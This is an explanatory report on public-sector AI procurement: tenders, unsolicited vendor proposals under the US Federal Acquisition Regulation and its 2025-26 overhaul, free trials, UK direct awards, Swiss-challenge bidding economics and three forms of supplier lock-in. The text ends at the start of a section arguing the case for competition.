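# Unsolicited Vendor Proposals and Lock-in in Public Sector AI Adoption

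## How governments buy AI

Public procurement is the process by which governments obtain goods and services from outside suppliers. Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) in public offices is obtained this way, because few governments, and very few cities, employ people who could build it. The term AI is used broadly in this field. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local governments in the United States, defines it as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes licence-plate readers and school bus routing programs as well as chatbots.

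Ordinarily, a government works out what it needs, publishes a request and lets suppliers compete to meet it. Sometimes the supplier moves first. It may send an unsolicited proposal, which is a written offer that answers no published request. It may also offer a free trial, charge a token price, or add an AI feature to software the government already owns. Some people welcome these vendor-led routes and others worry about them, partly because they may lead to lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that the buyer stays even when a rival is better or cheaper.

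### One purchase from start to finish

Larkford is a hypothetical American city with 300,000 residents. Its housing department receives 4,000 applications for rent assistance a month. Clerks read each one, check that the documents are there, and move urgent cases, such as an eviction next week, to the top of the pile. They are five weeks behind, and the head of housing would like software to do the first sort.

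The State of Oregon divides the purchasing process into more than twenty steps, from defining the need to reviewing lessons learned, while *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six. The number of steps matters less than who makes the decisions at each one.

The housing department decides that there is a problem and, to a large extent, what kind of problem it is. If it defines the problem as applications waiting too long, two more clerks or a shorter form might solve it. Defining the problem as the lack of an AI sorting tool rules out those options, so that only a software company can solve it.

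Market research comes next. Housing staff and the procurement office, the city's central buying team, find out what is for sale, talk to suppliers and watch demonstrations. They make no formal decisions at this stage, but they learn what to ask for, partly from companies that hope to win the contract.

The procurement office then chooses how to buy, mostly based on the expected price. For a large purchase it issues a tender, which American cities usually call a request for proposals. This document describes the need, lists the requirements and explains how the city will score the answers. The housing department writes the first draft, but another office may decide the final version. Under the City of Jacksonville's *Procurement Manual* (2023), for example, the chief of procurement determines the final specifications and sets the strategy for awarding the contract. The information technology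 (IT) department checks the product's security and whether it will work with the city's other systems. In some cities the IT department must approve the purchase, while in others, as Johnson and colleagues describe, departments can buy technology without consulting it.

A panel of city employees evaluates the proposals. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten evaluators each scored every supplier from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to pick three finalists for a live demonstration. Whoever writes the request sets the weights of the criteria months earlier, and those weights settle a good part of the result. Suppose supplier A earns 95% of the available marks on price and 70% on quality, and supplier B earns 60% and 90%. If price counts for 30 points in 100 and quality for the other 70, B wins by 81 to 77.5. If each counts for 50, A wins by 82.5 to 75.

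The panel also judges a written proposal and a demonstration, not the tool working on Larkford's own applications. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign a contract before they could use the systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. British law now allows a tender in which the shortlisted suppliers first build working prototypes, which partly solves this problem.

Lawyers for both sides negotiate the contract, usually starting from each side's standard template. They settle the price, length, ownership of the data, minimum security standards and indemnification, meaning who pays if, say, a rejected applicant sues the city for bias. Some city councils vote on every contract. Signing binds Larkford legally and also weakens its bargaining position, because until then it can still choose another vendor.

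After that, the housing department uses the system, and a contract manager checks invoices and complaints. Someone should also check whether the tool is missing urgent cases. The contract determines whether that person works for the city or the supplier.

Three years later the term ends, and Larkford can renew, run a new tender or go back to sorting by hand. A new tender would take months, and the clerks who used to do the sorting now have other jobs. The housing department and the procurement office therefore have less freedom in practice than they had at the start, though their formal options are the same.

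### Why governments compete their purchases, and when they don't

This process is slow, but governments have long accepted the delay for several reasons. Suppliers who fear losing to a rival tend to offer better prices. A public request gives every qualified firm the same chance at public money. Published criteria and multiple reviewers make it harder for an official to steer a contract to a friend or in return for a bribe. *Lessons learned*, a report on competition in public procurement by the UK's National Audit Office, warned that weak competition can lead to higher prices, inefficiency and poorer outcomes when no other safeguard replaces it.

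Competition takes work, however, since officials must write requests and read the answers, and several firms must prepare proposals that will lose. Governments therefore require the full procedure only for contracts above a certain value, called the threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Thresholds for Small Business Contractors* (2025), US federal officials could from 1 October 2025 use a government purchase card, which works like a credit card, for purchases below $15,000. They could follow simplified procedures for purchases below $350,000, or up to $9.5 million for off-the-shelf commercial products, which can include packaged software.

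The British thresholds are lower. Under *PPN 023* (2025), a government notice, the full procurement rules have applied since 1 January 2026 to contracts for goods and services worth £135,018 or more in central government and £207,720 or more in local bodies. Ministers revise these amounts every two years to reflect exchange rates and comply with a World Trade Organization agreement on government purchasing. American cities set their own thresholds, which vary a good deal.

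One city's procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that price thresholds are a rough way of sorting purchases by risk. This works well enough for school buses, where mistakes that cost little do little harm, but less well for AI. A Larkford clerk who pastes an applicant's medical letter into a free chatbot spends nothing, so no procedure based on price applies.

Another way to avoid a full tender for each purchase is a framework, a standing agreement with approved suppliers from which public bodies can order. In Britain, according to the government's training text *Module 5* (2024), an authority first runs one full competition for places on the framework. The agreement must state what buyers can order, which bodies may order it, how they will choose among the suppliers and how they will work out the price. A council can then place an order, known as a call-off, after a smaller contest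 among the approved firms. It can order without any contest if the framework already contains the core terms and an objective way of choosing the supplier.

Frameworks normally fix the list of suppliers for up to four years, which is a long time in AI. Under the Procurement Act 2023, British authorities can also set up an open framework, which may run for up to eight years but must reopen to new suppliers, first within three years.

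American states and cities do something similar through cooperative purchasing, which officials often call piggybacking. One state runs the competition and others adopt the contract, which saves a small city a great deal of work. However, many governments may end up bound by the same contract terms, including weak ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). In some circumstances, the law also allows a buyer to deal with only one supplier, which Americans call a sole-source contract and the British call a direct award.

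### What is different about AI

Larkford's old case software followed rules written by a programmer, such as "if the eviction date is within seven days, mark as urgent". An official could read the rule and object to it. A machine-learning system works out its own rules from past examples, and they may consist of thousands of mathematical operations that, as Eslami and colleagues point out, not even the developers can follow. The city can't inspect these rules line by line, so it can only test the system on cases and check the results.

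The supplier most likely hosts the system on its own computers. Larkford sends it the text of each application and gets back a label, "urgent" or "routine". The city sees the label but not the model, the trained program that produces it. The supplier may in turn be renting the model from one of the few companies that build the largest ones, in which case Larkford has no contract with the firm whose product is ranking its residents. Hosting also gives the supplier residents' data. Larkford needs to ask whether the supplier keeps that data and whether it trains future models on it, because the city can't tell either from using the system.

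Unlike a school bus, a hosted AI system can become a different product after a city buys it, because the supplier can replace the model overnight without changing the screen. The new model might be better on average but start marking letters in Spanish as incomplete, and the city would have tested only the old model before signing. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, therefore advises cities to buy AI as infrastructure that needs upkeep, with numbered versions, periodic reviews and agreed triggers for switching it off.

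General-purpose models add a further difficulty, because a tool that a city bought to sort applications can also draft the rejection letters. Staff may start using it for letters, which no one has tested it to do.

Governments can also acquire AI without buying it separately. Software firms add AI features to products that governments already own; Eslami and colleagues mention Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Renewing a broader technology contract can bring in AI too. If Larkford's case-management supplier had added a sorting button in its spring update, there would have been no request, no panel and perhaps no decision. The UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* suggests that buyers ask suppliers to declare the AI they expect to use in delivering a service. That helps at the next tender, but less when a supplier adds a feature partway through a contract.

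### Three forms of lock-in

Some dependence on a supplier is normal. *Managing technical lock-in in the cloud*, the UK government's guidance for public bodies that rent computing over the internet, uses "lock-in" only for cases where switching is difficult, slow and disproportionately expensive. The switching cost is everything a buyer must spend or lose to change supplier, and it builds up in three different ways.

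Technical lock-in comes from data and integrations. After three years the supplier holds Larkford's records of which cases were urgent and why, possibly in a format that no rival can read. City engineers have connected the tool to the case-management system, the document store and the staff login, and have adjusted their instructions and tests to suit one model. The remedy is portability, the ability to move data, settings and finished work to another system in usable form. Exporting the records is usually easier than moving the instructions, because instructions that took a year to get right for one model may work badly on another.

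Contractual lock-in comes from contract and licence terms such as a long minimum period, automatic renewal, an early exit charge, or a bundle in which dropping the AI tool raises the price of email. Buyers can get stuck even without such terms. Cloud suppliers typically let customers pay as they go and stop at any time, but the British guidance warns that stopping can be difficult for technical reasons.

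Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and lost skill. The guidance treats staff skills as one cause of technical lock-in, but they deserve a separate heading because exporting data cannot restore them. People prefer the product they know, and some suppliers offer free training, which can deepen the reliance. In Larkford the loss goes beyond software skills, because if nobody has sorted applications by hand for three years, the city may have no one left who can tell whether the machine is doing it well.

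Lock-in is sometimes worth accepting, because designing a service that could switch suppliers immediately costs money and often means giving up the current supplier's most useful features. The guidance asks public bodies to weigh value against portability, and gives large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as an example where high value may justify low portability. It also asks them to estimate, in the original business case, what leaving would cost and how long it would take once any discounts had lapsed. Some organisations also periodically rebuild a critical component with another provider to check their estimate.

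In its *AI Buyers Guidance*, the Crown Commercial Service, the UK's central purchasing body, advises buyers to address lock-in when they write and publish the specification, before they have chosen a supplier and when asking is easiest. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) recommends open competition around outcomes, so Larkford would ask for urgent cases to reach a clerk within a day and leave the technology to the bidders. The Partnership also expects even large and capable governments to build some parts themselves and buy others.

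### Where people disagree

Little of this is controversial, but people disagree about how much a supplier influences the decision by making the first approach. Larkford might have bought a sorting tool anyway, with a sales visit changing only the date, or the visit might have led it to see a shortage of clerks as a need for software.

People also disagree about how quickly governments should buy AI. Long tenders are intended to keep competition fair, but a large firm can wait a year for a contract, while a start-up may run out of money first. If that happens often, rules meant to protect competition are reducing it, and unsolicited offers or quick direct awards begin to look like a way for newcomers to win contracts. But if established suppliers win mainly because they already work with the buyer, faster buying might help them most.

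Some vendors offer agencies AI licences for a nominal price, such as one dollar. This is a good deal only if the agency can drop the licence when the price goes up; otherwise it has to pay the higher price. The dispute is over how much leaving costs and whether exit terms in a contract reduce that cost.

The remaining disagreements are about control. Many contracts now contain an audit clause, which lets the buyer or its agent inspect or test the system, its records or the supplier. It is unclear how useful such a clause is when the model belongs to a third company and runs on that company's machines. Some people would go further and make safety testing a condition of sale. The Federation of American Scientists favours using contract language for this because it can work without new AI legislation. Sceptics doubt that a buyer the size of Larkford, or even a national government, is an important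 enough customer to make a large AI developer change how it tests its models.

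## How a vendor's own proposal becomes a contract

A company may propose an AI system to a government office before anyone there has asked for one. The proposal does not authorize anyone to spend money. Someone has to decide whether the idea is any good and, separately, whether other companies should get a chance to supply it. The US federal government sets out this process in unusual detail in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for purchases by federal agencies.

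The FAR doesn't bind Larkford, because states and cities write their own purchasing rules, so this example uses a hypothetical federal agency that pays disability benefits. The agency has a backlog of appeals from people whose claims it refused. A company offers it a system that reads each appeal and predicts whether the agency will lose.

### What counts as an unsolicited proposal

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.6* (2026) sets six requirements for an unsolicited proposal. The idea must be innovative and unique. The company must have originated and developed it independently, and must have prepared the proposal without government supervision, endorsement, direction or direct involvement. The proposal must give enough detail for the agency to judge whether the work could be worth supporting. It can't be an advance proposal for a known need that the agency could meet through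 competition, or address a need the agency has already published.

If the head of the agency gives a speech about wanting to decide appeals faster, the company can respond with its idea, because a reply to a general public statement of needs counts as independently originated. Once the agency has published a request for appeal-sorting software, the company has to bid like everyone else. The company may talk to officials before it writes its proposal, which can save both sides time, but the proposal is no longer independent if those officials start shaping it. The regulation doesn't define the line between advice and direction.

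Official policy also directs new ideas first to the government's own programmes, such as broad agency announcements (open calls for research) and research schemes for small businesses. A company can submit an unsolicited proposal only if its idea falls outside the topics those programmes have published. An agency with an open call for AI research can therefore refer the company to that call.

Much AI software falls outside the definition of an unsolicited proposal. The regulation excludes advertising material and any "commercial product or commercial service offer", which means an ordinary product that the vendor wants the government to stock as an alternative to, or replacement for, something it already buys. A subscription to a general chatbot, offered in place of the agency's current one, is clearly excluded. The exact wording doesn't exclude a commercial product that replaces nothing,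 but such a product would probably fail the uniqueness test if several firms sold something similar.

The exclusion has an exception for innovative or unique configurations or uses of commercial products that the vendor offers for further development. The Public Contracting Institute, which trains people in government contracting, reads the rule the same way and stresses the condition of further development. In the example, the company could not submit its standard document-reading software, but it might be able to submit a plan to adapt that software to the agency's past appeals and study whether the predictions are accurate.

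A vendor with an ordinary product can still approach the agency, but officials treat the approach as a sales pitch. They don't have to log it, evaluate it or explain in writing why they turned it down. The formal process therefore barely applies to these approaches, which are the more common kind, until the agency decides to buy.

### The first check and the full evaluation

The company's proposal includes a short summary, its objectives and method, the proposed staff, a price and the preferred contract type. It must also name the officials the company has already contacted, which gives the agency a record of who knew about the idea early.

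A designated contact point at the agency first checks whether the proposal passes the six tests, relates to the agency's mission, has some overall merit and contains enough technical and price information to evaluate. Someone with authority to commit the company must also have approved it. If the proposal fails, the agency must promptly give its reasons in writing. The regulation sets no specific number of days for the check or the reply, so a small company could wait a long time for an answer.

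A proposal that passes goes to specialists for a comprehensive evaluation. They consider how original its methods are, its scientific, technical or socioeconomic merit and what it would contribute to the agency's mission. They also consider the company's capabilities, the qualifications of its key staff and whether the estimated cost is realistic. Evaluators can add other factors.

An evaluation of an AI system would need to cover how often it makes mistakes, whether it makes more of them for some groups of claimants, and what it would cost the agency to stop using it, but none of the listed factors does. As in Larkford's tender, the evaluators don't have to run the system on real cases, and here they don't have to compare it with a rival's either. The cost has to be realistic, but it need not be low, only believable for the work the company describes.

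### Why a good evaluation isn't enough

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a favourable evaluation of an unsolicited proposal "does not, in itself, justify awarding a contract" without full and open competition. The agency must return the proposal if its substance is available without restriction from another source or closely resembles a competitive purchase already under way.

Only a contracting officer can commit the government. Before the officer can negotiate with the company alone, the technical office that wants the work must evaluate the proposal favourably and provide the money. The officer must also publish notice of the planned contract where the rules require it, and obtain a justification and approval. This document explains why the agency is not holding a competition, and the right official must sign it.

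The justification has to rest on one of the seven exceptions in Part 6 of the regulation, which include urgency, national security and specific permission in a statute. The most relevant here applies when only one responsible source exists and no other product or service will satisfy the agency. Part 6 allows an agency to treat a company as the only source if the company has submitted an unsolicited research proposal that shows a unique and innovative concept, or a unique capability to do the research. The proposal must also offer something not otherwise available to the government, and must not resemble a pending competitive purchase.

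The definition of a "unique and innovative concept" is easier to meet than it sounds. The proposal must be original thinking that one source has submitted in confidence, and it must contain new or changed ideas or methods. No one else can have submitted it before, and it can't already be available within the federal government. The evaluator judges all this to the best of their knowledge. The company doesn't have to be the only one that could do the research.

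However, this exception covers research. The disability agency has a good case for using it to study whether software can predict the result of an appeal. To buy a finished system for 2,000 staff, the agency has to show that no other supplier's product would do the job, which is much harder when several companies sell tools that classify documents.

Notices help expose weak claims, because a rival that sees one can tell the agency it could also do the work. But the regulation waives the notice for a unique research proposal if publication would reveal the original idea. In those cases the agency relies mainly on its own evaluators to know what rivals can do.

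The agency may prefer to take the idea and hold a competition. Officials can't use any part of the proposal in a request to other firms unless the company agrees, although they can use ideas that are available without restriction from other sources. This protection gives companies more reason to share new ideas. It also creates some leverage, because the company can refuse to let the agency base a competition on its original method. But the company can't prevent a competition for software that sorts appeals, because that idea is already widely known.

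It is unclear how often companies win contracts this way. McAdams, Elling and Burkhart (2026), in *Unsolicited Proposals*, describe the process as overlooked and rarely used, but "low-risk and high-reward" for contractors. They are lawyers who advise such companies, and they cite their own favourable experience rather than a success rate. The risk is low for the vendor, which mostly loses the time spent writing a rejected proposal, but the agency also has to spend time reading it.

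### What the overhaul has changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The FAR Council, which issues the regulation, set out to remove text that was not "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". The White House budget office, OMB (2026), presents the result as a clearer and faster system, with a public review of the rules at least every four years.

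According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026), in 2025 the FAR Council issued model deviations, which are interim texts that agencies could adopt in place of the existing rules. In 2026 it began turning them into permanent rules, with a public comment period.

The Council posted the new text on unsolicited proposals on 30 September 2025, according to its notice, *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). That text, part of *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the six tests, the exclusion of ordinary commercial offers and the conditions for negotiating with one company. It changes "shall not" to "should not" in the rule against officials reusing a company's ideas, but still calls the rule a prohibition, so it isn't clear how much protection vendors have lost. Agencies "should", rather than "shall", return a proposal when its substance is available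 elsewhere. Companies must now include the contents that the older rule only recommended for a proposal.

Agencies may also refuse to consider a proposal that a company has sent to several agencies at once or distributed in bulk. This undercuts McAdams and colleagues' suggestion that contractors send identical proposals to several agencies to improve their chances. Bulk proposals take little effort to produce, especially now that AI can write them, but each agency would have to check its copy separately.

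The permanent rules were still incomplete in autumn 2026. On 23 June the FAR Council proposed new versions of 20 parts of the regulation, including Part 6 on competition. On 18 September it proposed 16 more, including Part 15, which contains the rules on unsolicited proposals. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that comments were due by 19 October and that the Council had given no date for final rules. Wiley expected the last four of the twelve proposals before the end of the year, according to its tracking page, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

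The older Subpart 15.6 remains in the official regulation, although nearly all agencies have adopted the deviations. A company has to check which text its chosen agency uses.

The proposed Part 6 would change who can approve a contract without competition. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), contracting officers could approve sole-source awards of up to $10 million at the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard, and up to $900,000 elsewhere. Hogan Lovells concludes that the proposal makes no substantive change to competition policy. The legal grounds would stay much the same, but a $6 million contract at the Defense Department would no longer need approval from someone more senior than the contracting officer, who may be under pressure to finish the deal.

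Rivals might also have less information when deciding whether to challenge an award. The National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) explains that agencies would no longer have to publicly announce awards above $5.5 million. They would still post a notice on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, but it needs to give only basic facts, such as the supplier, amount and date.

### Other lawful routes

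Since the formal process excludes most finished software, AI vendors usually need another route. The simplest is a purchase below the thresholds. Officials can generally use a government card without asking for rival quotes, and for purchases up to $350,000, a contracting officer can approach a single supplier if only one is reasonably available. The National Law Review reports that, under the proposed rules, agencies would not need to post a solicitation for these single-source purchases.

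Agencies can also order from frameworks, such as the Federal Supply Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA). An agency must justify limiting a large order to one supplier. In September 2026, the government proposed moving the detailed ordering rules from the FAR to GSA's supplement. It also wants agencies to consider existing contracts before starting new ones, which helps vendors already on a framework.

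An agency can also limit competition when its need is so urgent that a delay would seriously harm the government, and it can write the justification after the award. The contract must last no longer than the emergency requires, and normally no more than a year. Poor planning doesn't qualify, so the disability agency could not ignore its backlog for two years and then call it an emergency.

Research can also lead to a contract without a second competition. Under the Small Business Innovation Research programme, companies compete for early research funding, and agencies can then award follow-on contracts directly for work that grows out of it. The Defense Department can use prototype agreements, known as other transactions, which fall outside most of the FAR. If the department chose the participants competitively and the prototype succeeded, it can award them the production contract without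 another competition. A company might therefore beat several rivals for a prototype worth $2 million and then receive a production order many times larger without having to compete for it.

Some defence buyers use pre-approved marketplaces such as the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, where companies submit short videos about their technology and officials assess them against published criteria. Military buyers can then contract with a company that passed, without running another competition. The Defense Department also runs commercial solutions openings, which are standing calls for innovative commercial products. DFARS *Subpart 215.6*, part of the department's supplement to the FAR, extends the policy of directing new ideas to published programmes to these openings. A vendor with a finished AI product can therefore formally offer it to the military, but the product needs to fit a problem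 that the department has published.

An exception also arises from earlier purchases. For major systems and highly specialised equipment, an agency can treat the existing supplier as the only source if changing supplier would duplicate substantial costs that competition would not recover, or cause unacceptable delays. The Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard can do the same for highly specialised services. A high switching cost can thus become a legal reason not to compete the next contract. This is sensible if the costs were unavoidable, but an agency that failed to ask for portability in its first contract may also find it easier to avoid competition in the second.

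### Free trials and gifts

A vendor can also offer its system for free. The FAR has a category called a "contribution", but it covers only ideas that a company gives the government without planning to do more work, so a six-month trial with technical support does not qualify.

The Antideficiency Act, a law that stops federal agencies from spending money Congress has not provided, bars them from accepting voluntary services except in certain emergencies, partly because a volunteer might later ask for payment. Agencies can usually accept free services if the provider agrees in writing beforehand not to charge for them. An agency also generally needs legal authority to accept gifts, since they let it do more than Congress has funded. Under separate ethics rules, individual employees may normally accept gifts worth up to $20 at a time and $50 a year from the same source. A free licence for an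 official's personal use could easily exceed these limits.

Even a lawful trial doesn't entitle the vendor to a contract. The agency needs a legal basis for the purchase that follows, and it has to count the whole value. A contract with one free year followed by three option years at $200,000 each is worth $600,000, because options count toward thresholds under the FAR, so the agency cannot treat it as a small purchase. If the trial is a separate agreement with no option to continue, its value is zero, and the agency can start a new purchase when it ends. By then, though, agency staff may have spent six months using the vendor's product.

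A token price avoids most of the law on gifts because the agency is buying something. But it raises the issue of buying-in, which is selling below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later.

### Direct awards in Britain

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 has no special process for unsolicited proposals. If a vendor approaches a council, officials can discuss the idea before a tender as part of what the Act calls preliminary market engagement. They must make sure that the vendor doesn't gain an unfair advantage in any competition that follows. The council can award the contract without a competition only on one of the grounds for direct award listed in the Act.

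One ground covers a prototype, or other novel goods and services, for testing or research. The Act defines novel goods and services as those that a supplier designs or develops at the authority's request. The American approach is almost the reverse, because the idea has to originate outside government. A vendor that brings a finished AI system to a British council can't use this ground simply because the system is new.

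Another ground applies when only one supplier can do the work, either because it holds intellectual property or other exclusive rights, or because there is no competition for technical reasons. In both cases there must be no reasonable alternative. Every AI company owns rights in its own model, but this doesn't make it the only supplier if a rival's model can do the same job.

The Act also allows direct awards to an existing supplier to extend or partly replace what the authority already has. The authority must show that a different supplier's product would be incompatible or different in a way that causes disproportionate technical difficulties. As in the United States, dependence on a supplier can therefore justify giving that supplier more business. An authority can also buy similar goods or services again within five years of a competitive award, if it announced this possibility in the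 original tender.

Urgency justifies a direct award only if it is extreme and unavoidable, and the authority neither caused it nor could have foreseen it. An expired chatbot contract would rarely qualify, since the end date was in the contract. An authority can also switch to a direct award after a competition that produced no suitable bids. The remaining grounds are less relevant to most AI purchases, and include certain defence needs, goods from an insolvent supplier and services where the person receiving them should choose the provider.

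Before making a direct award, the authority normally has to publish a transparency notice explaining its grounds. The notice gives competitors a chance to object, although a start-up that doesn't monitor public notices may miss it.

### Letting rivals challenge the proposal

Many of these rules leave an official to choose between negotiating with the vendor alone and holding an ordinary tender. Negotiating alone rewards the vendor for its idea but gives the government no other price to compare. A tender supplies other prices, but the vendor may lose the contract after doing the early work. The Swiss challenge is a compromise that governments have used mostly for infrastructure such as roads and airports. The government publishes the main features of the vendor's proposal, invites rivals to improve on it and gives the first vendor an advantage in the competition.

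The original proposer's advantage can be a right to match the best rival offer, which the Philippines wrote into its infrastructure law in the 1990s, or a scoring bonus, as in Chile and South Korea. The choice between them strongly affects whether rivals bid.

In a hypothetical contract, a vendor proposes a price of 10 million. A rival could do the work for 8.4 million and would bid 9 million, so it would make a profit of 600,000 if it won. Preparing the bid costs 100,000, and the rival doesn't know the first vendor's price or costs. The rival's expected gain from bidding is its chance of winning multiplied by 600,000, minus 100,000. The chances in the table are assumptions about what the rival might believe before it bids.

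| Rule | Rival's estimated chance of winning | Rival's expected gain | Result if the rival bids 9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed tender, no advantage | 50% | 200,000 | Rival wins; government pays 9 million |
| Right to match | 15% | −10,000 | First vendor can match and win; government pays 9 million |
| 5% scoring bonus | 35% | 110,000 | Rival wins; government pays 9 million |
| 15% scoring bonus | 10% | −40,000 | First vendor wins; government pays 10 million |

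With a right to match, the rival wins only if the first vendor can't or won't do the work for 9 million. In this example, the rival needs at least a one-in-six chance of winning to cover the cost of bidding. If it thinks the chance is 15%, it doesn't bid, and the government pays 10 million. The right to match can get the government the lowest price only if a rival pays for a bid that it will probably lose. The first vendor also has less reason to start low, because it can lower its price later.

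The first vendor has also spent longer studying the job and may know better what it will cost. If it declines to match 9 million, that may be because the work costs more. The rival then wins mainly when it has underestimated the cost, so a careful company will bid higher or not bid.

Rivals can plan for a scoring bonus more easily than for a right to match. If the first vendor bids 10 million, a 5% bonus means the government scores that bid as 9.5 million, so a rival that bids 9 million still wins. With a 10% bonus, the two bids tie. With a 15% bonus, the government scores the first vendor's bid as 8.5 million, so that vendor wins and is paid 10 million, a million more than the rival asked. A small bonus therefore keeps some competition, while a large one can be worse than a right to match.

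These effects are weaker for software that already exists. If the rival could adapt an existing product and spend 20,000 on its bid instead of 100,000, a 15% chance of winning would give it an expected gain of 70,000, so it would probably bid even against a right to match. Rivals are more likely to stay away from a custom AI system, because they might have to study the agency's records and build a demonstration before bidding.

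In the United States, rules limit how agencies can reuse proposals, so an agency would generally need a company's consent to publish its original idea and invite competing bids. The company might agree if it had the right to match the best rival bid, but might refuse if it would get only a small bonus in the scoring.

A government can also pay the first vendor for its preparation and then run a competition on equal terms. In the example, a payment of 200,000 would bring the total cost to 9.2 million and leave the rival's expected gain at 200,000. The World Bank Group's 2017 guidelines on unsolicited infrastructure proposals discuss this kind of developer's fee alongside bonuses and rights to match. It is hard to decide how much the preparation was worth because the vendor has an incentive to exaggerate its value.

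New South Wales, Australia, relies mainly on a uniqueness test. Its guide to unsolicited proposals lets the state negotiate with a single company if that company can offer something competitors can't. Otherwise, the state can seek bids on the open market. This approach avoids paying rivals' bidding costs or discouraging rivals by giving the original proposer a right to match their bids. But officials have to judge what competitors could offer without seeing their bids, which is difficult because a new AI model can make a product less unique within a few months.

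## Two views of vendor offers and contracts without competition

The rules let officials reject almost any unsolicited proposal, but they also allow several ways to buy from the vendor who sent it. People disagree about how readily governments should use these options. The officials rewriting the American rules want agencies to buy quickly and stay open to suppliers' ideas. Competition researchers, campaigners and some British members of Parliament (MPs) worry more about what the public loses when no rival gets to bid.

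The two sides share some goals. Kevin Rhodes, who leads the rewriting as head of federal procurement policy at OMB, wants agencies to "attract stronger competition" as well as deliver faster. Dame Chi Onwurah is a former engineer who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* (2026), she supports the British plan for a digital state but criticises its main suppliers.

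### The case for speed and suppliers' ideas

A tender begins with a list of requirements, and officials can only list things they have heard of. An agency that has never seen software read an appeal letter is unlikely to ask for it, but the vendor knows what its product can do. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, gives a small example. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that no one had asked for. GAO concluded that vendor-driven buying can bring agencies new capabilities sooner, but warned that without contract terms written for AI, they risk unexpected costs and a system that grows less reliable over time.

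McAdams and colleagues, whose clients are contractors, make a similar case for unsolicited proposals. They present such proposals as one of the few ways to win a contract without competition that don't require special status or waiting for the government to identify a need. They may be right that good ideas reach agencies this way, but they don't argue that taxpayers would pay less.

Delay probably matters more for AI than for most things governments buy. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. In GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*, Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department, said that the abilities of AI models double every seven months, so six-month-old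 market research is out of date before anyone writes the contract. At that rate, models would become about eleven times more capable over a two-year purchase, though this is a loose measure. An agency whose tender described the best chatbot of 2024 in detail would have bought the wrong product in 2026.

In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOT Advisor*, Chaudhry calls for modular contracting, which means splitting a large requirement into shorter pieces. The agency would order through an existing government-wide contract in fixed-price stages of six months, so that it could change course twice a year. Chaudhry doesn't propose abandoning competition, since suppliers would still have competed for their place on the government-wide contract.

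Supporters of fast buying also think trials teach officials more than documents do. Larkford's panel had only documents and a demonstration. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said in September 2026 that GSA had started its AI deals because agencies wanted to try the technology before "committing to a lengthy acquisition". Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the deals as a way for agencies to experiment on low-risk uses, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). In Britain, the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025), written by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, recommends that public bodies scan for useful products, pilot them and scale up the ones that work. The law firm Burges Salmon says the plan would also cut red tape in procurement.

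Trials work best with more than one supplier. Maven, a US military programme, uses AI to find possible targets in aerial and satellite images for people to assess. Its officials told GAO that they gave several AI vendors fairly small contracts and tested their products before committing to anything larger. This is quicker than a full tender and still lets the buyer compare products.

GSA also argues that when agencies negotiate alone, a software company can charge each one the price it would charge a small customer. Its OneGov programme instead negotiates with manufacturers for the whole government. In GSA's April 2026 announcement, *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*, its administrator, Edward Forst, credited the savings to "the power of buying at scale". Josh Gruenbaum, who then headed GSA's purchasing arm, described federal spending as negotiating leverage in Fox Business'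 *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. The government can use its size this way without a tender, but only if the seller believes the government might walk away.

Rhodes himself focuses mostly on the people who apply the rules. In Washington Technology's *The hardest part of FAR reform is culture, not the rules* (2025), he said the rulebook grew past 2,000 pages because it served as "a checklist and a counter against litigation". An officer who fears a lawsuit follows every step, whether or not it improves the purchase. By July 2026 the overhaul had cut the text by about a quarter and removed 3,000 mandates that no statute required, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Acquisition overhaul is providing needed ‘discretion’ for tech adoption, procurement chief says* (2026). In the same article, Rhodes told officers to consider anything that the remaining text doesn't forbid.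 He expects their habits to take about five years to change.

GAO's interviews also show that buying AI quickly can leave agencies with less control over vendors. The Defense Department first funded Maven without clear written requirements so that it could get the technology quickly, and officials then found that they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements to the follow-on contracts. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used an existing contract to meet a deadline for an AI tool that helped write local disaster plans, but the contract didn't let FEMA require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

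### The case for competition

Ramsay Eyre, in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a paper for Vanderbilt University, wants agencies to settle their objectives before they look at products. In Eyre's view, they should then drop the purchase if their own staff could build a suitable system or if the job can be done without AI. A vendor's offer reverses this order because it starts from the product.

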